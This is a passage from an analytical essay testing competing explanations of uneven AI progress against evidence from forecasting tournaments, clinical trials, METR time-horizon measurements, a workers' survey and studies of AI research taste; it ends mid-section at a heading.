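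ForecastBench, the other main comparison, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it tested. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi had also passed the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

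Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so improving machines are being compared with an unchanging set of human forecasts. Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that forecasters who score well on ForecastBench's market questions may be doing little more than staying close to the current market price. ForecastBench gives them that price, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August reliably beat it. Neither objection applies to the Metaculus comparison, which collects new human forecasts each season and hides them from the bots. It also points to near parity.

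This parity applies to ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which matters to anyone using forecasts to test the five explanations.

The tournaments don't show that practice on past outcomes caused the improvement. Metaculus describes GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, as a program that gathers news from several services, calls general models such as GPT-5 and combines several runs. Much of its skill probably transferred from the general training of those models. The engineering around the models has also begun to matter more. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, each with one general model, a standard prompt and a news service. At least one of these bots reached the top ten in each of the five earlier tournaments that Metaculus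 lists, but none did in spring 2026.

### Clinical results depend on what researchers check

The quickest check in medicine is whether an answer matches a known diagnosis, and AI does very well by that standard. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it got 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47% for physicians. Every case already had an accepted diagnosis, so answers could be checked without delay and with little noise, whereas real patients often leave a clinic without a diagnosis.

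Expert ratings of real care take longer to collect, but they also favor AI. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave some clinicians an AI tool that reads their notes and warns them of possible mistakes. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.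 Experts again preferred the AI group's work and were more likely to rate its diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate.

The trial's main difficulty was that treatment seldom failed and that recovery depends on much besides one consultation. Delay was less of a problem, because each outcome was known after only two weeks. Detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 22,000 patients by the usual standards, even if patients were randomized instead of clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest effects on rarer events, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000.

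The result also depends on how clinicians responded to the tool's advice, which they often did not fully follow. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases.

The MASAI trial in Sweden took much longer to produce a result, and the result was more useful. It compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Its main measure was interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Among 105,934 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's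 *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). That is about 82 women with AI and 93 without. The result shows that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, but the difference is too small to show that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening also found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

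A two-year wait for outcomes slows a clinical trial more than it slows training a model. Hospitals keep old mammograms along with records of who later developed cancer, so a developer can train a model on them, just as it can with old news. A new drug has no past outcomes to consult, so a trial has to wait for them.

### When the comparison is missing

For a single patient, the effect of a treatment is the difference between two outcomes:

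effect = outcome with treatment − outcome without it

Doctors can see how a patient fares with a treatment or without it, but not both. Using other patients to estimate the missing outcome can be very misleading. Suppose a drug cuts deaths among severely ill patients from 40% to 30%, and doctors give it to all of them but to none of the mildly ill, of whom 5% die. In the records, 30% of treated patients died, compared with 5% of untreated ones. A model trained on these records could predict deaths very accurately, as measured by its Brier score, and still wrongly estimate that the drug increases the risk of death.

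More records of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. A randomized trial fixes the problem for the average patient because it assigns the drug at random, so the two groups are otherwise alike. It still doesn't show what would have happened to any one person in the other group.

Event forecasting has the same difficulty when someone wants advice instead of a prediction. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue, so a forecaster could correctly link victory with a downturn that the Democrats didn't cause. AI does worse even on the simpler conditional version, which asks only what is likely if the Democrats win. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Alexander wrote, and the experts he consulted think AI is still behind top superforecasters.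 Conditional questions get an answer when the condition comes true, so a missing comparison can't fully explain AI's weakness on them.

### How the explanations fare

The verifiability explanation predicted slow progress in forecasting events because the answers come late, but progress was fast. Its defenders can reply that what matters is how easily a practice attempt can be checked, and attempts at past questions are easy to check. That is fair, but it makes the explanation's forecast depend on whether anyone finds a usable archive of such questions. The explanation does better in a narrower form, in which noise and missing comparisons slow progress and delay matters only where no archive exists. The clinical results fit this version but aren't a clean test of it, because the studies used different AI systems and all except the MAI-DxO study measured people working with AI.

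Event forecasting is one of the better results for the data explanation, which predicted that news archives would lead to fast progress. Treatment choice exposes a weakness in the explanation, because the number of records doesn't show whether they contain a fair comparison between treatments.

The task-length explanation also implied fast progress on both kinds of work. This was right for events and known diagnoses, but the explanation can't account for the Kenyan trial, where the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes. The tacit-knowledge explanation implied that clinical work would be difficult. MAI-DxO's results are only partial evidence against it, because the simulated cases already described the patient's condition in words. The success of specialized forecasting bots gives the commercial-effort explanation some support, though Alexander estimates that general models are only about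 six months behind them.

Researchers could test the effects of delay, noise and missing comparisons separately in a game. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilization, to study causal forecasts, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. Researchers could use the same setup to train several copies of one model on the same questions. One copy would get its results late, another would see a single playthrough instead of the average of a hundred, and a third would never see what the other decision led to. If the first copy learned almost as well as a copy with none of these limits, and the third became much worse at choosing decisions, that would suggest delay matters less than missing comparisons.

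## Long tasks with quick checks, and tasks without them

A doctor may spend eleven minutes with a patient and never learn whether the advice was right. A programmer may spend a month on a program that tests can then check within minutes. The task-length explanation predicts that AI will get good at the consultation first, because it holds that AI fails more often on longer tasks of any kind. The verifiability explanation predicts that AI will get good at the programming first, because the result can be checked quickly.

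To decide between the rival explanations, researchers need results on long tasks that are easy to check and on short tasks that aren't. Until late 2026, they had many results on the long tasks but few on the short ones.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Before November 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigns a length to each one. Professionals attempt the task, usually about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a usable time this way and relied on an expert's estimate.

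A model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores each attempt. METR fits the logistic curve for task length to these results and uses it to find the 50% time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that doubling the length of these tasks lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6 on average. A model with a four-hour horizon should therefore succeed about 65% of the time on two-hour tasks and 35% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

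The horizon measures tasks by how long they take human professionals, though people often take it to be the time a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The timed professionals know their field but not the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

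Even within this suite, task length leaves a lot of the variation in success unexplained. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, GPT-5 should have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

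Every task in the suite has a scoring program, so the suite can show how much task length matters when checking is easy. It can't show how much easy checking itself matters, because it has no hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

### The judgment tasks of November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in their November 20 update. According to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a working week. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven-month average between 2019 and early 2025.

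The update also added open-ended tasks that require the kind of judgment AI researchers use, according to Newsroom America. These include designing evaluations (tests of AI) and scoring philosophical arguments, the two tasks on which models did badly.

The philosophy result is better evidence for the verifiability explanation. Designing a good evaluation can take a researcher weeks, so both explanations predict that models will struggle with it. But a person can read and score an argument in far less than a week, so if length is the main obstacle, a model that can do a week of programming should score arguments easily.

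This comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the two results use different standards. A model reaches a one-week horizon by succeeding on half of the week-long tasks, while the philosophy test compares models with people. A model could reach that horizon in programming and still be worse than a good programmer. People also disagree about philosophy, so a model may lose points for a defensible opinion. The tacit-knowledge explanation also predicts weakness in philosophy, since philosophers learn to judge arguments largely by discussing them with other philosophers.

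A single measurement also can't show how fast models are improving. If their scores on philosophical arguments rise as quickly over the next year as their success on long software tasks, the verifiability explanation is wrong about the rate of progress, even if models started further behind on the arguments.

### How checks make long tasks easier

Quick checks also make a task's length matter less, because they let an agent repair its mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. Without checks, its chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If a reliable check follows each step and the agent can try each step up to three times, its chance of getting through one step rises to 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%, and its chance of finishing all 100 to about 90%.

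Claude's agents probably benefited in this way when they translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which could check each intermediate theorem. Judging by a time horizon of about a week, such a large project would have seemed hopeless. METR might not count it as one long task, because the agents could divide it, but they could do so safely only because Lean would catch errors in the pieces.

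This calculation depends on checks along the way. An agent that gets a single verdict at the end can learn that something went wrong but not where. METR's scoring programs grade the submitted solution, so an agent usually has to find its own mistakes before submitting. That may be one reason success falls so steeply with length on tasks that a program can score.

### Disputes about the measurement

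Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it better than METR's did.

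This weakens the simplest version of the task-length explanation, in which every extra step adds the same risk. It weakens the overall explanation less, because the time humans took still predicted difficulty well across the full range of software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, adds that the task suite has few very long tasks and that the estimates of how long humans take to complete them are more often guesses.

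*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people can't finish is harder than the successful times suggest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's plot shows.

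A different objection is that the plot measures what developers are already working on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and that most involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, two skills OpenAI had openly targeted. Success on one or two more tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably.

That would weaken the plot as evidence for the task-length explanation, because the commercial-effort explanation predicts the same rise. To tell the two explanations apart, METR would need long tasks that are just as easy to check but that no developer has a reason to practice. More precise estimates of how long the tasks take people wouldn't help.

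### Does length matter in other kinds of work?

In 2025 METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen was 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

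The task-length explanation can't explain that gap, because it compares tasks of the same length. The verifiability explanation also explains it poorly, since a program can check whether an agent has changed a setting or filled in a form. On one of the computer-use benchmarks, 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A shortage of recorded clicks, or a lack of interest from developers at the time, seems a better explanation.

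Tesla's software had a doubling time of about 20 months, compared with about three months for a mathematics contest. A driving error is often obvious at once, but the software can't practice by crashing cars on real roads. This fits Karpathy's version of the verifiability explanation, in which a model needs a practice environment it can restart.

Length hardly mattered for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps to the reasoning, because the question stays about the same size. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. These results support the idea that length matters only when it adds steps that depend on one another.

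#### The workers' survey

The MIT survey by Mertens and colleagues covers much more of the economy. The researchers wrote up to two realistic examples of each task, 12,078 in all, and had five of 41 models answer each example. People with experience of the work, rather than a program, rated each answer from 1 to 9, and they also estimated how long the task would take. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better.

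The models scored at least 7 on 60% of the examples, at least 8 on 49.7%, and 9 on 27%. Tasks ten times longer had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. This is strong evidence against the claim that task length determines failure regardless of the kind of task.

The relationship between task length and success is too weak for a time horizon to mean much. METR sets aside benchmarks on which doubling the task length typically lowers the log-odds of success by less than 0.25. In the MIT survey the figure is about 0.08, and only 0.12 in the steepest group of occupations. The best models succeed on 70% of 90-minute tasks, and extending the fitted curve from there gives a 50% horizon of around 2,000 hours, or a working year. Yet their 80% horizon was never more than about five minutes. Neither horizon can sensibly be compared with METR's. In the survey, the length of task that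 models could manage doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's update, but the failure rate took more than two years to halve.

Rater error may explain part of the flatness. Suppose the true success rate falls from 90% on short tasks to 40% on long ones, but raters reject 30% of good answers and accept 30% of bad ones. The measured rates would be 66% and 46%, so a fall of 50 points would look like a fall of 20. If raters also miss more mistakes in the answers to long tasks, the curve would be flatter still. A ten-hour task that ends in a few hundred words is easy to misjudge. The survey can't distinguish an AI that handles long tasks well from one whose mistakes people don't notice.

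Larger models gained most on short tasks, while newer models gained about equally on short and long ones. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training in combining the parts of a long task. This would fit the verifiability explanation if that training relied on automatic checks, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

The table gives results for some of the 22 occupation groups. The last column shows the change in log-odds when a task gets ten times longer.

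| Occupations | Success rate | Average length of task | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | No clear effect |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 hours | No clear effect |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
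| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours | −0.24 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | No clear effect |

This ranking seems to count against both the data and tacit-knowledge explanations. Law came last despite having some of the largest written archives of any profession, and repair came first even though repairers learn much of their trade by hand. Task length explains little of the 19-point gap between them. Legal tasks took about twice as long as repair tasks, but on the survey's overall slope that would lower success by only about two points.

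But the survey left out the part of repair work that the tacit-knowledge explanation is about. It excluded purely physical tasks and put every necessary fact into the prompt, so it covered only text that a repairer might write or read. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could diagnose a strange noise in an engine.

It is better evidence against the data explanation, but still not very strong, because a lawyer may reject a document over one wrong sentence while a repairer may accept instructions that are roughly right. A fairer comparison would have the same people rate answers from both fields for factual mistakes. Computing also scored below the overall average, despite the large amount of public code and AI's success in programming elsewhere. Models in the survey answered in text and couldn't open files or run programs, which probably hurt them most in jobs where people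 do both all day.

### Gradable tasks and ordinary work

METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, so developers can readily train models on similar ones. People may also prefer to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

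The last result comes close to a direct test, because changing the grading method doesn't change a task's length. It suggests that models have learned to pass automatic tests better than to do everything a colleague would want. However, a person reviewing the whole work also applies more requirements than a program does, and any stricter standard lowers the success rate.

The figures OpenAI published on November 18, 2026 come from work its own researchers needed done. Without help, its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four hours, according to Udinmwen. By contrast, a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks should succeed about 90% of the time on a three-hour task, if METR's usual slope still applies.

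Some of this gap may come from how people measure task length. METR says its professionals probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. If a three-hour job for an OpenAI researcher would take an outsider 15 hours, METR's curve would predict about 70%. Some of the agents may also have used models older than GPT-6 Astra. But researchers presumably delegate the jobs they think an agent can do, so 46% would be too high an estimate for all their work.

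OpenAI's results also varied a lot by kind of work, with 79% success on training-run checks and 25% on complex inference code. If success falls with task length at the rate METR found, length alone could explain that gap only if the inference tasks were about 16 times as long as the checks. The two kinds of work couldn't then both take two to four hours.

The verifiability explanation doesn't account for the inference result very well either. Engineers can test fairly quickly whether inference software runs, how fast it is and whether its output has changed. Some faults may appear only under heavy use, which would make the quick tests less reliable. The data explanation could account for the result if OpenAI's internal code differs from most public code, although the company could train its models on that internal code. Commercial effort seems the least likely explanation, because few companies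 would gain more than OpenAI from automating this work.

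## Solving set problems and choosing research questions

When OpenAI's researchers delegate a task to an agent, they have already decided that the task is worth doing. The agent gets a set problem with a test of success, such as whether a program runs faster. A research question has no such test, and its value shows only years later, in what other people build on the answer.

The verifiability explanation therefore forecasts that the gap between AI's skill at solving problems and its skill at choosing them will widen. The data explanation forecasts that the gap will narrow, at least for judging ideas that someone has written down. Researchers seldom record the ideas they drop, but citations, peer reviews and grant decisions provide millions of judgments of the ideas they pursue.

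According to the tacit-knowledge explanation, researchers learn to judge what is worth working on from their supervisors, and an archive can't replace that training. People usually call this judgment taste. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who feared that without people of "exceptionally well-developed taste" a field could break up into insignificant branches. *TastyBench* divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Strategic taste is harder to study, so most experiments give a model the topic and test what it does next.

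### AI ideas before and after the experiments

Research ideas from AI can look better than they are. In an earlier study by Si and others, experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI ideas as more novel than those from human researchers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament.

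Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one about language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, could adjust the experiments but not the core method, and wrote short papers. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. The table gives the average scores out of 10:

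| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant when each project counts once.

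Part of the fall may come from how the system picked its ideas. Anyone who picks a few ideas from thousands because they look good will tend to include some that are worse than they look. This fits the verifiability explanation, since reading a proposal turned out to be a poor check on it. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers found more exciting in advance even tended to be less exciting afterwards.

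Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, ran a larger test with newer models. Their agents read the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers people published in the same fields in 2026, using the overlap among those papers as the human level. The proposals' overlap with the papers reached about 26% of that level in the earlier work cited and 18% in ideas.

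The agents came closer to people on what to study than on how to study it. In machine learning systems, the best set of proposals from Llama 4 Scout shared a problem with 12.1% of the human papers, compared with 28.3% when the human papers were matched against each other. For the proposed approach, the figures were 1.3% and 4.0%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in turning a known problem into a concrete plan, so tactical taste may be at least as hard for AI as strategic taste.

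However, agreement with other researchers is a doubtful measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas but got the worst ratings from blind reviewers. Across all six models, AI proposals trailed the human papers by only 4 points out of 100 on presentation but by 20 on expected success. These ratings are also predictions, and the earlier experiment gives us reason to distrust them. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026.

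### Learning taste from the record

Models without special training have mostly been poor judges of research ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more accurate than chance at predicting which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals, and the models rated unsound ideas as sound.

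Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had AI safety researchers score proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher saw a clear difference. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, did so 60% of the time, and most models were close to chance. With so few pairs, a model's result could be off by 10 percentage points either way. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so the test may measure first impressions.

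Training on recorded verdicts has produced much better results. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair having clearly more citations. They used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, and the model scored 83.1% on papers published after the training period. Accuracy rose steadily with more training data, as the data explanation predicts.

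But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so a strong general model may already have learned most of what it could learn from the citation record. Predicting citations from an abstract is also easier than choosing a question, because the abstract usually shows whether the idea worked.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, removed that clue. They cut published papers down to the research question and its theoretical framing, then asked which of four tiers of journal had published each one. In management research, they compared their models with journal editors and editorial board members:

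| Who judged the management papers | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
| A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about the tier | 40.3% |
| 48 editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| A small model trained to imitate past decisions | 59.2% |

The small model had learned from only 4,479 examples. In the other seven fields, the best trained models were right between 55.0% and 85.5% of the time.

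This is good evidence for the data explanation and hard to explain by verifiability, because imitation beat reinforcement learning on the same records. But Gong and colleagues tried only one reinforcement learning setup, and the same general method worked well on citations. As with event forecasting, a defender of the verifiability explanation can also reply that the archive itself provides a quick check.

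The result also weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation. The editors barely agreed on the exact tier, yet a model that had never worked with a supervisor learned the pattern in their field's decisions. Some of what it learned may be superficial. When the researchers shortened the descriptions, one small model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while the larger GPT-4.1's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

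More seriously, every question in the test had already led to a published paper. What journals accept also depends partly on fashion, so predicting it is different from knowing which research will matter.

A model that judges well can be used to train one that proposes ideas. Tong and colleagues did this, and three leading models judged the trained system's ideas better than the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar gain from rewards based on citations. Both gains are in estimated impact, and scores of this kind fell sharply when people carried out the AI-generated ideas in Si and colleagues' study.

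### Who chose the problems of 2026?

People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, dates from 1859. The unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May, had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Nature describes how Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve one of more than 1,000 problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

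This record partly reflects what gets noticed. A solution to a famous problem makes news at once, but a new question has no reputation yet, so the list of successes would look much the same if AI had also posed some excellent questions. Models do choose smaller questions while working on a set problem. For example, Claude reached its earlier partial result on the zeta function after being told to prove the whole Riemann hypothesis.

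Experts have seen little sign of important new concepts from AI. After OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", as Alberto reports in *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Brown also said Astra had failed at other major problems, but OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes the next month, so such remarks can go out of date quickly.

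Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* likewise points out that none of the results it discusses needed an extensive new theory. The unit distance counterexample used algebraic number theory, and an expert in that subject who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such expert had a reason to look. Erdős had supplied the question, but noticing its connection to algebraic number theory still took a kind of tactical taste.

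Generating conjectures was an early use of AI in mathematics. A mathematician interviewed by Scientific American calls pattern recognition and hypothesis generation the first phase and proof the next. But finding a pattern in data that a mathematician has picked is easier than deciding which objects deserve study. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* attributes AI's lack of taste to its limited access to the wider context from which questions arise. If that's right, giving AI more of this context could help, and the missing skill may not be entirely tacit.

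Another mathematician, Deng, expects people to supply new theories and frameworks while AI handles the technical details, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. But Deng adds that mathematicians will redefine "technical details" as AI improves. That makes the prediction nearly impossible to refute unless someone defines the term in advance.

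#### Research inside AI companies

AI companies divide the work in a similar way. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up very little of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence about their ability to plan, since decisions take few words and OpenAI may not want to delegate them.

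Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports some progress on smaller choices. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

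Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so those figures don't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The change between models is more informative. It was about 0.5 in log-odds over five months, more than the typical gain for a whole year in Mertens and colleagues' survey. If tactical taste keeps improving at that rate, the verifiability explanation's forecast of a widening gap will look doubtful, at least for choices whose results appear within a single session.

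### Trying every question

A system that can solve problems with little enough effort might not need to choose them well. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Sontag imagines "theorem mining", in which AI continuously produces theorems, conjectures and connections between fields. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which depends more on running many experiments than on rare insight.

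Anthropic's best example is the problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

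The cost of trying every question depends on where the questions come from. At OpenAI's price of under $2,000 per problem, attempting all of Erdős's 1,000 or so problems would cost about $2 million. That is affordable only because Erdős had already chosen the problems.

Without such a list, the number of possible questions grows very quickly. *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?* describes a system that starts from zero, the operation of adding one, and equality, and builds new concepts step by step. It has hundreds of options at each step, most of which lead to trivial statements or to concepts it already has. With 200 options, five steps give 320 billion possibilities, and checking them at a cent each would cost $3.2 billion. If one in a million passed and a mathematician spent ten minutes on each, reading them would take about 27 working years. Earlier programs narrowed the search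 by favoring short definitions and widely applicable concepts, which is itself a simple form of taste.

Human attention matters even if computing becomes almost free. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are only its residue, which would make a billion unread theorems worth very little. Producing more ideas also doesn't guarantee better coverage. When Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals up to 17-fold, the overlap with human research rose only slightly and then leveled off.

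Trying everything works best where a computer can run and score the experiment. Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out research ideas, or roughly $2,700 per idea. If agents can do the same work reliably for much less, developers could train models on the results of their own ideas. A model's choice of research questions would then be easier to check in machine learning, and the verifiability explanation would forecast that the gap between solving problems and choosing them will narrow there, but not in fields where an experiment takes years.

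### Evidence against each explanation

A fair test of any explanation would need ideas that someone carries out, since expert ratings and citation forecasts can both reward ideas that only sound promising. These observations would count most against each explanation:

| Explanation | Observation that would count most against it |
|---|---|
| Verifiability | Models catch up with leading researchers at choosing questions in a field where results take years and nobody has a usable archive of past choices |
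| Data | A model trained on millions of citations and reviews picks ideas that work no better than an untrained model's picks |
| Tacit knowledge | A model trained only on written records picks questions that turn out as well as those of experienced supervisors |
| Task length | Models complete research projects that take a person months, but still can't make a ten-minute choice between two proposals as well as a researcher |
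| Commercial effort | Developers spend heavily on training research taste for several years, and it improves no faster than skills they have ignored |

Claude Fable 5's result on *TASTE* is already fairly close to the kind of observation that would count against the task-length explanation. By April 2026, an earlier Claude model could handle software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, but in August the best model tested on *TASTE* did only slightly better than chance at a much shorter task.

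## Checkable tasks with little data or commercial demand

Tasks that are easy to check but worth little to anyone who trains models can separate the verifiability explanation from the commercial-effort explanation. Karpathy expects fast progress on "anything that looks like puzzles with correct answers", which includes puzzles nobody would pay to have solved. The commercial-effort explanation predicts slow progress on those puzzles, and so does the data explanation where few people have recorded solutions to them.

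Tasks that are easy to train but not lucrative are probably common. Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index of how well each occupation suits reinforcement learning with its pay. The index is somewhat higher in better-paid jobs, but they found no clear link after accounting for seniority. Pay is only a rough guide to what a developer could earn from a skill, and developers could probably find customers for some high-scoring jobs, such as running a power plant. Even so, ease of training and commercial value may go together in AI mainly because developers look for work that has both.

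### What developers pay for

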